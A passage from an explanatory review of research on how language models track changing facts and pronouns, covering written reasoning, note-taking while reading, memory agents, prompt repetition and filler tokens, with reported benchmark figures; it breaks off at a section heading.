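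Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) make a more recent and better controlled comparison in *Computation, Not Memory*. Their models act as agents, issuing one command at a time to a small file system. They must archive every unlocked log file and never touch a locked one. Occasionally, a background event flips the lock on a file. The agent sees which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. It can always work out the current state because the whole history stays in the prompt.

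The researchers tested the same models with reasoning switched on and off. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked file. With reasoning, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%, depending on how much earlier text stayed in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate was 15.2% without reasoning and between 3.4% and 4.8% with it.

Better tracking doesn't explain all of this improvement. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule on a log file 112 times. In 106 of those cases, the history had plainly described the file as locked and no later event had changed that, so the model had nothing to update and simply failed to act on what the text said.

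In a narrower experiment that isolates the changes, Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B 122 pairs of histories. In each pair, a file's lock changed once, leaving the file locked in one history and unlocked in the other. Without reasoning, the model moved the locked file in 17 pairs and the unlocked file in only 4, as if the change had never happened. With reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 and the unlocked file in 37. For Qwen3.5-9B, tested on 303 pairs, reasoning cut moves of the locked file from 98 to 7 but did not increase moves of the unlocked file. Reasoning made this model more cautious, with little sign that it tracked the file's state any better.

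The content of the reasoning mattered. At 400 saved points in the task, the researchers varied the text just before the command. With no reasoning, 49% of Qwen3-8B's attempts hit a locked file. Replacing the reasoning with an equal length of dots left the rate at about 47%, so extra computation alone didn't help. The model's own reasoning cut the rate to 6%. An accurate table of every file's location and lock cut the rate only to 32%, and because the model then moved more files, it broke the rule no less often overall. A correct record wasn't enough, because the model also had to work out what the record meant for its next command.

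Records also go out of date. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked before an event locked it. When the model answered without fresh reasoning, it wrongly moved the file in 10 cases if the researchers had deleted its old notes and in 31 if they had kept them. With the notes kept, reasoning again reduced the errors to 21. Most of these involved files that had already switched between locked and unlocked, and the model seemed to confuse one announcement with another. In a rerun, labelling each event with its place in the sequence halved these errors from 26 to 13.

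Two other results count against written reasoning as a general remedy. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) paired reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same series and tested them on what characters in a story or conversation believe. The reasoning models did better on one benchmark, worse in every pairing on another, and worse in most pairings on a third. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), small models learned to track values through a series of updates. The written steps grew in proportion to the number of updates. A method that carries the state forward internally kept the context the same length and did better on sequences longer than those in training.

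### How much is left to repair

Drożdż and Heilbron argue that the box task makes tracking look harder than it is. They used short stories that read more like ordinary prose, and the largest models they tested followed these almost perfectly without any reasoning. In one story, Anna puts a postcard into a box, moves a scarf from a basket to a drawer, finds a watch there and puts it into the box. The model then has to say where the postcard is.

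In August 2026, researchers reported that a model with 410 million parameters matches people's accuracy on stories about objects being moved. Earlier work with boxes had suggested that models need at least seven billion parameters and heavy training on code. Replacing the objects with nonsense words or absurd choices, such as a volcano, changed accuracy by no more than three points, so the models weren't just guessing where a key or a postcard usually goes.

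The 410 million figure depends on how the researchers tested the models. They gave each model two continuations of a story, one consistent with it and one not, and checked which one the model gave the higher probability. Guessing scores 50% on this test, and people scored 79.3%. Pythia models' scores rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. When models had to name the place themselves, versions of OLMo 2 trained to follow instructions scored 55.3% at 1 billion parameters and 65.6% at 13 billion. The box task is harder still, because a model has to list every object correctly.

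The comparison with people also needs care, because the time limits left participants little chance to take notes, while a model can look back at every word. Kim and Schuster had anticipated this problem and suggested that a fair test would let people reread the text after hearing the question. The two researchers had no trouble with the boxes when they could reread the text themselves.

Large models make almost no errors on stories like Anna's, so there is little for written reasoning to repair. Llama 3.3 70B hardly ever got them wrong. But these stories name the object that moves, and no object in the published examples moves more than twice, so a model only has to gather what the story says about that object. Written reasoning helped when people swapped the objects in their hands. After three swaps, Llama 3 70B, the predecessor of the same size, was close to guessing at 38%, but it got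 86% when it wrote out its reasoning.

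## Self-Notes: writing while the text is being read

In the tests with swaps, switches and file locks, the models read the whole prompt before they wrote anything. With Self-Notes, a method Lanchantin and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2023, the model writes while it is still reading. The models they used are now old, so their figures are mainly of historical interest. But the main difficulty is still that the model may have to write before it knows the question.

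### How a note gets into the text

As a language model reads a prompt, it predicts each next token even though the prompt already contains it. Systems normally ignore these predictions, but Lanchantin and colleagues use them to decide when the model should take a note. They choose a set of start tokens and a set of end tokens. The model reads until its most likely next token is a start token, then writes until it produces an end token or reaches a maximum length. The note stays where the model wrote it, and the model continues reading.

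Suppose the text is x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ and the model writes a three-token note after x₂. The text becomes x₁, x₂, n₁, n₂, n₃, x₃, x₄, so the model has the note in its context when it processes x₃ and x₄. A scratchpad would come after all four original tokens.

One of their examples is a story about a ball, a box and a key:

| The model reads | The model writes |
|---|---|
| Mary has the ball. | (nothing) |
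| The ball is inside the box. | Who has the box? Mary has the box. |
| The key is inside the box. | Who has the key? Mary has the key. |
| Who has the key? | Mary has the key. |

In these stories, anyone who has an object also has the container it is in. The first note follows from the first two sentences, and the second note combines the first with the sentence about the key. When the model reaches the question, it only has to copy the answer. A scratchpad contains the same two steps, but the model writes them after the question and has to look back for the sentences it needs.

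Notes on a computer program work the same way. After `e = 3; e++`, the model writes that e is 4. If a later line adds one more, the model writes that e is 5, so the latest value is always in a recent note.

### Results with GPT-2

Lanchantin and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. One answered directly, one wrote a scratchpad after the question, and one took notes while reading. The training examples for the last two included the correct steps. The tests were harder than the training. For instance, the models were trained on stories where the answer depended on one or two facts, then were tested on stories where it depended on four.

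| Test | Direct answer | Scratchpad | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, four facts | 37.4% | 94.2% | 97.8% |
| Program variables, 101 to 200 statements | 24.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% |
| True-or-false variables, 9 to 19 statements | 71.3% | 73.7% | 75.2% |
| Which chess piece is on a square, after more than 80 moves | 82.9% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Where a chess piece moves next, after more than 80 moves | 39.8% | 29.9% | 41.8% |

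The huge gap on program variables arose largely because the scratchpad model ran out of space. GPT-2 can hold only 1,024 tokens, and the model had to copy out every statement in the program, so it often reached the limit before it could answer. Few current models would run out of space on such short programs.

When the scratchpad fitted, notes usually had only a small advantage over it. On the four-fact stories, writing after the question raised accuracy by 56.8 points, and writing while reading added another 3.6. The exception was predicting chess moves, where the scratchpad made the model worse. The researchers suspect that it couldn't learn to copy out the pieces and predict a move at the same time.

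A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it can write down after reading what it didn't write down while reading. Timing matters much more for state-space models, which compress everything read so far into a state of fixed size. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs*, study a chain of lookups in which the entry found in one table determines where to look in the next. They prove that a model with L layers can follow a chain of L + 3 tables only if d²p grows at least in proportion to N/L³, where d is the number of values in the state, p is the number of bits per value, and N is the number of entries in each table. This limit still holds if the model writes out reasoning after the input. But if it can write one note after each input token, a single layer can follow a chain of any length with a state of roughly log N bits.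 As with the earlier proofs about transformers, training might not find such a model.

### Did the content of the notes matter?

Each note adds computation as well as information, so Lanchantin and colleagues tried replacing the notes with meaningless underscores. The cleanest comparison is the test of which chess piece is on a square, because a real note there is a single token naming the piece. Underscores raised accuracy from 82.9% to 84.8%, while real notes raised it to 94.8%. In the stories, underscores worked better where notes would have gone than at the end. So extra computation in the right place helps a little, but the content of the notes accounts for most of the gain.

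They also ruled out extra training data as the explanation. Notes add questions and answers to each story, so 10,000 training stories with notes supplied about 80,000 question-answer pairs. A direct-answer model trained on about twice that many pairs still did far worse than the model trained with notes.

Two more tests show how much the answers depended on the notes. When the researchers stopped the trained model from writing notes, its accuracy fell to 29.0% on four-fact stories and 9.2% on long programs. It did worse on both than the model that had never seen a note, probably because text without notes was now unfamiliar to it. When they supplied correct notes instead, accuracy rose to 99.8% and 100%. With its own notes, the model had scored 85.0% on long programs, so nearly all the remaining errors came from wrong or missing notes.

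### Learning what to write

Supplying correct notes for training takes work, but even a small number helps. On the stories, including notes in 1% of the training examples (100 stories) was enough to beat direct answers, and the benefit levelled off when around 25% of the examples had notes.

Lanchantin and colleagues also tried to do without example notes. A model that trains on stories followed by questions learns to produce questions as well as answers, so they let it question itself after each sentence and inserted its answers into the text. This barely helped at first:

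| Method, each step added to the last | Accuracy on four-fact stories |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 57.9% |
| Plain notes | 61.8% |
| Making the model five times as likely to start a question | 68.2% |
| Writing several sets of notes and keeping the one that led to the most confident answer | 79.1% |
| Fine-tuning on texts that include the model's own notes | 85.8% |

The direct-answer figure is higher than in the earlier table because this model had ten times as many training stories. Plain notes helped little because the model hadn't learned which questions to write. It often wrote questions about something the text had just stated.

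Larger models could take notes after seeing a few examples in the prompt. With Llama 2 70B, notes beat chain of thought by 40.3% to 37.4% on program variables, 96.2% to 94.5% on simple arithmetic problems, and 59.9% to 55.9% on GSM8K, a harder set of school maths problems. Direct answers scored 23.3%, 33.3% and 16.5%. As with GPT-2, writing out the reasoning helped a lot, and doing so early added a small further gain. Current reasoning models have had far more training in writing after the prompt, so these margins are a poor guide to how much notes would help them.

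### Writing before the question is known

A model can note everything in a short story. One test story ends by asking where a ball is. The model wrote about a dozen notes while reading, more than half of them about things unrelated to the ball, such as a basket and a key, and still answered correctly. A novel contains far too many facts for this, so the model has to guess which ones will matter.

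Putting the question before the text removes most of the guesswork. Repeating the whole prompt does too, because the model then reads the text again after seeing the question. Neither is possible when a user thinks of another question after reading the first answer.

Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, measured how much early writing helps when the question is unknown. They split maths problems into background and question, and had models write out useful inferences from the background alone. Once given the question, the models needed only about a fifth as many tokens to reach the same accuracy. The early inferences helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background. When models could write at length after seeing the question, they did slightly better without the early inferences. The researchers suspect that irrelevant inferences distracted the models.

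Tokens written early may also be wasted. Lin and colleagues estimate that writing in advance can cut the average cost per question by a factor of 2.5 if ten questions share the same background. This assumes that tokens written while a user waits cost ten times as much as tokens written in advance. Writing in advance is much less economical when there is only one question.

A note can also be wrong, and Self-Notes has no step for deleting or correcting one. Suppose Tom says he moved "it" to the suitcase, and only his next sentence makes clear that he meant the ticket. A note written between the two sentences may say that the passport is in the suitcase. The model then reads the rest of the text with this false statement in its context. If it had waited one more sentence, it could have got the referent right.

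The scratchpad version of the ball story shows how an early mistake can persist. The model first wrote that Bob had the ball. It later worked out correctly that John had the box containing the ball and that the box was at the farm, which was enough to locate the ball, but it answered that the ball was "at the ball". This is only one example from a small model, but outdated notes also misled Qwen3-8B in the file-lock experiments.

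### Reading and writing at the same time

With Self-Notes, the model has to stop reading while it writes. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StreamingThinker*, removed this pause. They trained small Qwen3 models to comment on each sentence as it arrives, for example by summarising it, clearing up an ambiguity or drawing a conclusion. The model can skip irrelevant sentences. After the last sentence, it answers immediately, after combining its notes, or after combining them and checking its reasoning.

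StreamingThinker stores the text and the notes separately, so the model can process the next sentence while still writing about the last one. As a result, it processes each sentence without seeing the notes. The notes can inform later notes and the final answer, but they can't change how the model represents the rest of the text. If a model is unsure about "bank", the Self-Note "river bank" could help it interpret the next sentence as it reads. In StreamingThinker, the same note would help only once the model started writing about that sentence.

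Tong and colleagues fed in text at 150 words a minute, about the speed of speech, and measured how long a user would wait for an answer. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on maths problems (GSM-Symbolic) and on questions that combine facts from several passages (HotpotQA):

| Method | Maths, question first | Maths, question last | HotpotQA, question first | HotpotQA, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
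| Read everything, then reason | 85.5%, 47.7 s | 84.2%, 48.2 s | 57.5%, 20.4 s | 56.6%, 48.5 s |
| Notes, then answer | 42.1%, 0.7 s | 47.6%, 0.8 s | 54.4%, 0.7 s | 53.2%, 1.6 s |
| Notes, then bring them together | 84.2%, 6.0 s | 83.7%, 9.2 s | 58.1%, 3.9 s | 57.5%, 5.9 s |
| Notes, bring together and check | 85.6%, 9.8 s | 84.4%, 20.5 s | 60.3%, 6.5 s | 59.1%, 12.1 s |

On the maths problems, notes alone gave about half the usual accuracy, even when the model knew the question from the start. To reach the usual accuracy, the model needed a further round of reasoning after the last sentence. The notes helped mainly by allowing this final round to be much shorter.

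Putting the question last had little effect on accuracy when the model reasoned at the end, but it made the model slower. On HotpotQA, where the texts were roughly 1,500 tokens long, the model wrote nearly 1,200 tokens before answering, even when it answered directly. Without the question, it had no basis for choosing which sentences to skip.

The table's comparison favors StreamingThinker in one respect, because StreamingThinker learned from reasoning produced by larger models, while the model in the first row had no extra training. When Tong and colleagues gave an ordinary read-then-reason model similar training, it beat StreamingThinker on all six of their test sets, by between 0.5 and 5.3 points. StreamingThinker's advantage is therefore speed, mainly when input arrives gradually and the model can reason while it waits for the rest.

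They also tested a version that inserts notes directly into the text, much as Self-Notes does. When the question came first, its best accuracy on the maths problems was 84.3% after 15.5 seconds, which was slower and slightly less accurate than writing in parallel. They attribute this to the pauses in reading and to a format unlike anything in the model's original training.

### Notes that replace the text

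Notes can stand in for a document that is too long for a model to process at once. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a model read 5,000 tokens at a time. After each chunk, the model rewrites a memory of up to 1,024 tokens, and the system discards the chunk. Every prompt includes the question, so the model can select relevant information. Training rewards correct final answers. A seven-billion-parameter model scored 81.3% on documents of 7,000 tokens and 71.9% at 3.5 million tokens. Without this method, its base model fell from 52.3% at 7,000 tokens to 1.6% at 896,000. Computation grows only in proportion to the document's length, because the model never processes more than one chunk and its notes at a time.

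*Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) points out that discarding the text makes an omission permanent, because the model can't return to what it has overwritten. Knowing the question doesn't fully prevent such omissions. Suppose the question is where Maya's passport is. An early page mentions that somebody took a blue suitcase up to the attic, and a much later page reveals that the passport was in that suitcase. The model might leave the suitcase out of its notes because nothing about it seems relevant on first reading.

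Ji, Weng and colleagues (2026) designed *MemReread* for this situation. *Look Back to Reason Forward* had proposed letting the model search its earlier notes, but a search can't recover a fact the model never wrote down. MemReread checks its notes at the end and, if something is missing, generates a narrower question and rereads the document. In the passport example, it would reread to find out where the blue suitcase went.

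Ji and colleagues tested four-billion-parameter models on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, in contexts of 8,000 to one million tokens. Average accuracy was 44.6% for MemAgent, 46.3% for the system that searches old notes, and 58.4% for MemReread. But MemReread needs up to three more passes through the whole document. A version that rereads only the most relevant chunks scored 53.1%.

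Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pensieve Paradigm*, give the model more control by letting it decide which chunks to open, what to note and when to delete the original text. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 84.2% on questions about novels, compared with 77.9% for an ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size. On questions about long chat histories, it scored 64.4%, compared with 54.1%. It used only a quarter as much context, but took about 20 rounds of reading and writing per question. The model could also search the text by keyword, so the gains can't be attributed to its notes alone.

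Taking running notes can be slow even with large current models. In *The Model Knows When to Stop*, Alyobi, Eltahir and colleagues (2026) used them with Qwen3.5-397B on 503 multiple-choice questions about long documents. Reading every document to the end took 86 hours, about ten minutes per question, and gave 53.5% accuracy. Stopping once the model's answer was confident and no longer changing took 40.4 hours and gave 54.1%. Alyobi and colleagues suggest that repeatedly rewriting the notes can disturb a settled answer, but a difference of only about three questions is weak evidence for this.

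For open-ended questions, they instruct the model to keep "unresolved candidates, and contradictions" in its notes. This is sensible when a pronoun is unclear, because the model can keep both possible referents in its notes until a later sentence shows which one is meant.

The papers on these newer systems don't report separate scores for pronouns or ambiguous words. The closest is a diagnostic test by Ji and colleagues that includes tracking variables through a long text. The only fact that explicitly mentions the subject of the question appears near the end. Rereading improved accuracy, and more passes improved it further. Searching old notes made the model less accurate than it was with no notes. The set of short stories from 2023 is still the most direct evidence that writing while reading helps a model keep track of who has what.

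## Repeating the prompt: a second reading without reasoning

One remedy that takes less computation than reasoning or notes is to send the whole prompt twice and have the model answer right after the second copy. The model writes nothing before its answer, so any gain must come from processing the longer prompt.

### What the second copy adds

In the prompt "After he moved it to the suitcase, Tom told Maya that the passport was safe. What is in the suitcase?", "he" and "it" come before the words that show what they refer to. When the model processes "it", the passport hasn't yet appeared, so the model can only connect the two later. It can still answer correctly, because it can use "it", "suitcase" and "passport" together when it processes the question.

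With two copies, the same words have more to draw on:

| Word | What it can read |
|---|---|
| "it", first copy | "After he moved" |
| "suitcase", first copy | The same words, plus an unresolved "it" |
| "it", second copy | The whole first copy, including "Tom", "the passport" and the question |
| "suitcase", second copy | All of that, plus a second "it" that may now carry the right referent |

Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, work out the pattern for any number of copies. With k copies, attention divides into k(k+1)/2 blocks, one for each pairing of a copy with itself or an earlier copy. In blocks that pair a copy with an earlier one, every token can attend to the whole earlier copy. These blocks make up (k−1)/(k+1) of the total, which is a third with two copies and two thirds with five.

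They fine-tuned seven open models to label individual words, such as names and words that signal an event. For all seven, repeating the text gave a higher average score than the usual remedy, which is to let tokens attend to later ones. The difference ranged from 0.1 to 3.1 points. These tasks depend on what comes after a word, as the example with "it" does, but they don't test pronouns.

### The Google experiment

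The best-known test of prompt repetition is *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025). The three Google researchers ran it in February and March 2025 on seven models: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek V3. They used five public benchmarks of general knowledge, science and maths, and two tasks of their own. They ran the three multiple-choice benchmarks twice, with the question before the options and then after them, which made 70 tests across the seven models.

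When they asked the models not to reason, repeating the prompt significantly improved performance in 47 tests and significantly worsened it in none. Their threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but if repetition made no difference, chance would produce only three or four significant improvements and about as many significant declines. The gains were larger when the options came before the question. This fits the explanation, since in that order the model first processes the options without having the question.

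The largest reported gain was on NameIndex, a task that gives the model 50 names in a row and asks for the 25th. With the prompt repeated, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.33% to 97.33%. The names aren't numbered, so the model has to count. The description "the 25th name" picks out one person, Paul Sanchez in the published example, but in the first copy of the prompt it comes after all 50 names. When the model reaches Paul Sanchez in the second copy, it already has the question.

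In the other custom task, MiddleMatch, the model sees a list of 40 names drawn from a pool of ten and must say, for instance, which name comes between Carlos Davis and Bruce Phillips. All seven models gained a lot on both tasks, and three copies of the prompt often did much better than two. But the researchers designed these tasks to show repetition at its best. If all 14 of those tests were wins, the public benchmarks accounted for 33 wins in 56 tests.

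A control prompt had periods in place of the second copy, filling the same length. Accuracy did not improve, so the models gained from the repeated words and not from the longer prompt.

Repetition didn't lengthen the answers. A model can process both copies in parallel, so repetition didn't slow the answers either, except for the Claude models on very long prompts. At the prices for Claude Fable 5.2, a second copy of a 1,000-token prompt costs as much as 200 tokens of reasoning. The overhead grows with prompt length, however. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that a second copy doubles the memory for stored vectors and quadruples the computation for attention during prefill.

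Their own results are less impressive. Repetition raised the average score of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, from 66.9% to 68.5% across seven benchmarks. It lowered the score on two of them, including MMLU, a broad knowledge test, where the score fell from 62.5% to 60.3%. Repeating only the 15% of tokens that were hardest to predict gave nearly the same average, 68.3%, with about 60% of the memory. This shortcut may work poorly for reference errors, because pronouns are often easy to predict, so it might not repeat the second "it", which is the word that needs rereading.

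*Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question neither helped nor harmed on three sets of questions about facts and passages. We would expect this if the benefit of repeating a prompt comes from rereading the passage.

### Facts in an unhelpful order

In the story of the blue suitcase, the trip to the attic comes before the fact that the passport was in the suitcase, but a model needs those facts in the reverse order to locate the passport. If the prompt contains the story twice, the model can learn that the passport was in the suitcase from the first copy, then use the trip to the attic from the second.

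Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024) prove in *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models* that k copies of a text contain any k of its facts in every possible order. For example, if a text gives three facts in the order C, B, A, then three copies contain them in the order A, B, C, with one fact from each copy.

They tested this with ten lists of three numbers. A prompt might include the facts that 381 comes immediately before 512 in list 0 and, later, that 512 comes immediately before 1021. The question asks for the first number in the list that contains 1021, so the model has to work backwards. Five models scored between 0% and 60% when the prompt appeared once, and repeating it raised their accuracy by 30 to 70 points.

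Qwen2.5-7B improved at first as copies of the prompt were added, but then declined. The decline disappeared when the prompt described only one list instead of ten, which suggests that the other nine distracted the model more with each copy.

The method also worked on questions that link facts from several Wikipedia articles. On those that need four linked facts, Llama 3.1 8B's score for overlap with the correct answer rose from 34.9 to 65.1 with two copies, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 61.0 to 67.0. A smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, gained less than two points with two copies and lost 12 with three.

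### Extra tokens with nothing to read

On some tasks, a longer prompt helps even if the added text is only *filler tokens*, which have no bearing on the question, such as dots or a count from 1 to 300. However, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that filler tokens did not improve the performance of Claude 2 or GPT-3.5.

Ryan Greenblatt returned to the question in December 2025, in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. He gave models 907 fairly easy competition maths problems and made them answer immediately with a number:

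| Model | Problem once | Five copies | Problem once, then a count to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2% | 29.8% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 19.1% | 18.4% |

Gains of less than two points may be due to chance. For Opus 4.5, dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as counting. When Greenblatt told the model to expect filler but supplied none, it scored 45.8%, so the gain came from the filler tokens, not the instructions. On a set of arithmetic problems, however, filler that counted to 100 cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%, while ten copies of the problem raised it to 68.3%.

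*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what models compute while processing the filler. One of its questions is the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. In DeepSeek V3, the first number tended to appear in the representations of the early dots and the second in those of later dots. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, the two numbers were usually there but the sum was missing.

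To check that the model used these values, the researchers copied the stored vectors for 100 dots from one question into another. In 409 pairs of algebra problems, this changed the answer 34.7% of the time. In 6.4% of pairs, the model gave the answer to the problem the dots came from. The answers therefore depended partly on what the model had stored at the dots, which a reader can't see.

Filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because the model hadn't yet read the question when it processed the dots. With 25 dots after the question, DeepSeek V3's computation looked like its usual single pass spread over more positions, and not much like written steps. Brauer and colleagues caution that this comparison is visual and covers only one task.

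Other models respond less well. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that most kinds of filler badly harmed one model's multiplication and had no effect on its arithmetic. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), the effect on small open models depended on the model and the kind of filler.

Counting helped Opus 4.5 on maths problems as much as repetition did, so its gain from repetition isn't evidence that a second reading improved its understanding. The gain may have come from extra computation. Rereading better explains the gain on the list of names, where periods didn't help. Qwen3 235B also seems to have benefited from the repeated words, since counting helped it little.

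### How much of a trace is rereading?

Leviathan and colleagues also ran 28 tests in which they told the models to think step by step. Repetition won only 5 of these, lost 1 and tied 22. The researchers had expected this, because models often begin their reasoning by restating the prompt and so already get a second copy.

If so, some of the benefit of written reasoning may have little to do with reasoning. A trace that opens by copying out "he moved it to the suitcase" contains a new "it". Because this "it" comes after "passport", the model can represent it as referring to the right thing. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) points out, for prompts that include images, that generated text only adds new representations and never revises those of earlier tokens. Copying out a sentence can work around this limit, but a model can't copy out an image in the same way.

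Reasoning models often restate the prompt. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) lists restatement among the regular types of sentence in reasoning traces. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) found it at the start of 71% to 86% of traces from three open reasoning models on school maths problems. For one of the models, 63.8% of traces with a restatement were correct, compared with 57.2% of those without one, although the problems in the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

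To test for cause and effect, they took traces that had led to wrong answers, cut each one in half and let the model continue. In one condition, they first inserted a phrase about needing to look back at the question. This raised the share of correct answers from 15.9% to 26.2% for a distilled DeepSeek model and from 21.3% to 29.3% for Qwen3-8B. A base model without reasoning training stayed at 10.6%. But the phrase also implies that something may have gone wrong, so it could have helped by prompting the model to check its work.

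Hao and colleagues then fine-tuned models on two versions of the same traces, with and without the opening restatement. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 94.2% on the school maths problems when trained with the restatement and 90.8% when trained without it. The distilled DeepSeek model scored 78.2% with it and 80.5% without it. Restating the problem evidently helps some models, but the results don't show that it is a large part of what reasoning does.

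Greenblatt's figures suggest that rereading can account for only a small part of the benefit of reasoning on competition problems. With 12,000 tokens for reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of them, about 45 points more than when it answered immediately. Giving it five copies of the problem added only 6 points. The file-lock experiments support the same conclusion, since an accurate table of every lock prevented far fewer errors than the model's own reasoning did. On the list of names, however, a second copy brought Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to 97%, leaving almost no room for reasoning to improve the result.

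### Errors that a second copy leaves in place

When the prompt is repeated, the model can use the whole first copy as context for each word of the second, but both copies pass through the same layers. Repetition therefore makes it no easier for an early layer to use a result that the model computed in a late layer of the first copy.

In the tests with the fishing rod, the cue already came before the ambiguous word "bank", so when the prompt is repeated, the second "bank" gains no new clue to its meaning except the question. The model may settle on the riverside sense just as late for the second "bank" as for the first. Repetition is more likely to help when the cue comes after the word, as in "I see a bank. I am holding a fishing rod."

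Long chains of changes are harder still, because the model can run out of layers. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the general form of this limit assumes a standard conjecture in complexity theory. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that blank tokens don't lift this limit. Even if the number of blanks grows as a power of the prompt's length, an idealised transformer can solve only problems that split into a fixed number of parallel stages. The same limit should apply to extra copies of the prompt, because two copies are a longer prompt.

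Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that, within that limit, blank tokens can substitute for a second reading of the prompt. A model that processes each token using only earlier ones can in principle imitate a model that also uses later ones. The prompt's length times the number of layers is enough blanks for this. For a 1,000-token prompt and 40 layers, that is 40,000 blanks.

If Maya and Tom swap the contents of their bags a thousand times, though, a model given the story twice must still track all thousand swaps with the same number of layers, while a written trace can follow them one by one.

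## Pronouns: prompted reasoning against trained reasoning

Pronouns appear in almost every text, unlike sequences of a thousand swaps. Studies have found that prompting ordinary models to reason makes them worse at handling pronouns and that training models to reason makes them better, but the studies compared very different models.

### Two tasks

In coreference resolution, a model identifies whom a pronoun refers to. For example, when a janitor warns a child not to step on a wet floor "for his work not to be undone", "his" refers to the janitor.

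In the pronoun fidelity task, the model fills in a missing pronoun. In one example, an accountant has eaten a big meal, "so her stomach was full", and a taxpayer needs coffee because "their day had started very early". The next sentence is about the accountant's charges for preparing tax returns, with a blank before "charges" that should be filled with "her". To answer correctly, the model has to learn from the first sentence that the accountant is "she", work out that the blank refers to the accountant and not the taxpayer, and choose "her" over "she" or "hers".

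### One sentence about somebody else

The accountant comes from RUFF, a dataset of more than five million short texts that Gautam, Bingert and colleagues introduced in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (2024). They built the texts from templates covering 60 occupations and four sets of pronouns: "he", "she", singular "they" and the neopronoun "xe", a recently coined alternative to the traditional ones. Between the introduction and the blank, a text can have up to five distractor sentences about a second person with a different pronoun. Two people each filled in 600 of the blanks, and both got 99.8% right.

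The researchers tested 37 models with 11 million to 70 billion parameters, the newest from 2023. Adding one distractor sentence lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. With five distractors, Llama 2 70B scored 37%, while guessing among the four pronouns would score 25%. In models that read from left to right, as chatbots do, most errors repeated the distractor's pronoun. MosaicBERT, a far smaller model that can use the words on both sides of a blank, still scored 87% with five distractors. The test is also lenient because the right pronoun is always the first in the text.

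Later models have the same weakness. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, gave ten models a choice of three pronouns and had them answer immediately. Adding one distractor lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B from 93.2% to 82.0% and that of Llama 3.1 70B from 90.4% to 48.8%.

Trinley and colleagues found three competing processes inside the models. A model can retrieve the pronoun bound to the person, repeat the most recent pronoun, or use the pronoun it associates with the person's occupation. A formula combining all three closely matched the models' preferences, with the last two accounting for most of the match. In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers switched off a single attention head (one of the parallel units that carry out attention) that had been copying recent words. Accuracy on 50 test examples rose from 46% to 90%.

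Extra grammatical clues don't remove the problem. German articles and nouns also show gender. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) found that the models it tested almost always matched masculine and feminine pronouns to these clues when the text mentioned only one person. Accuracy still fell sharply when the text also mentioned a second person. With one such distractor, 72% of Llama 3.3 70B's errors repeated the distractor's pronoun.

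If the errors come mainly from a preference for recent pronouns, a reasoning trace could help by making the right pronoun the most recent one, as when a model writes "the accountant is 'she'" just before answering. A trace that ends with the taxpayer's pronoun would make the wrong one the most recent. This is a guess, since neither Trinley and colleagues nor Mewes and colleagues tested models that reason.

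### Prompting a model to reason

Gautam and colleagues tried prompted reasoning on RUFF with only one model, Google's 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5-XXL, which they picked because it had done well and consistently without reasoning. After each question they added either "Let's think step by step" or a longer instruction to the same effect. The model could write up to 128 tokens and then had to give its final pronoun.

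The two instructions were meant to make the model list each person with the matching pronoun, but both lowered its accuracy and made its results vary more with the wording of the question.

The researchers suggest hallucination as a possible cause. They also found that the model's "reasoning" often just stated an answer instead of working step by step, and that its final answer didn't always match. When they scored the answer in the reasoning instead of the final one, accuracy was almost the same as for direct answers on texts without distractors, but still lower on texts with them. Later work cites this result as evidence that chain-of-thought prompting makes models worse with pronouns, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one old model that produced hardly any chain of thought.

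### Training a model to reason

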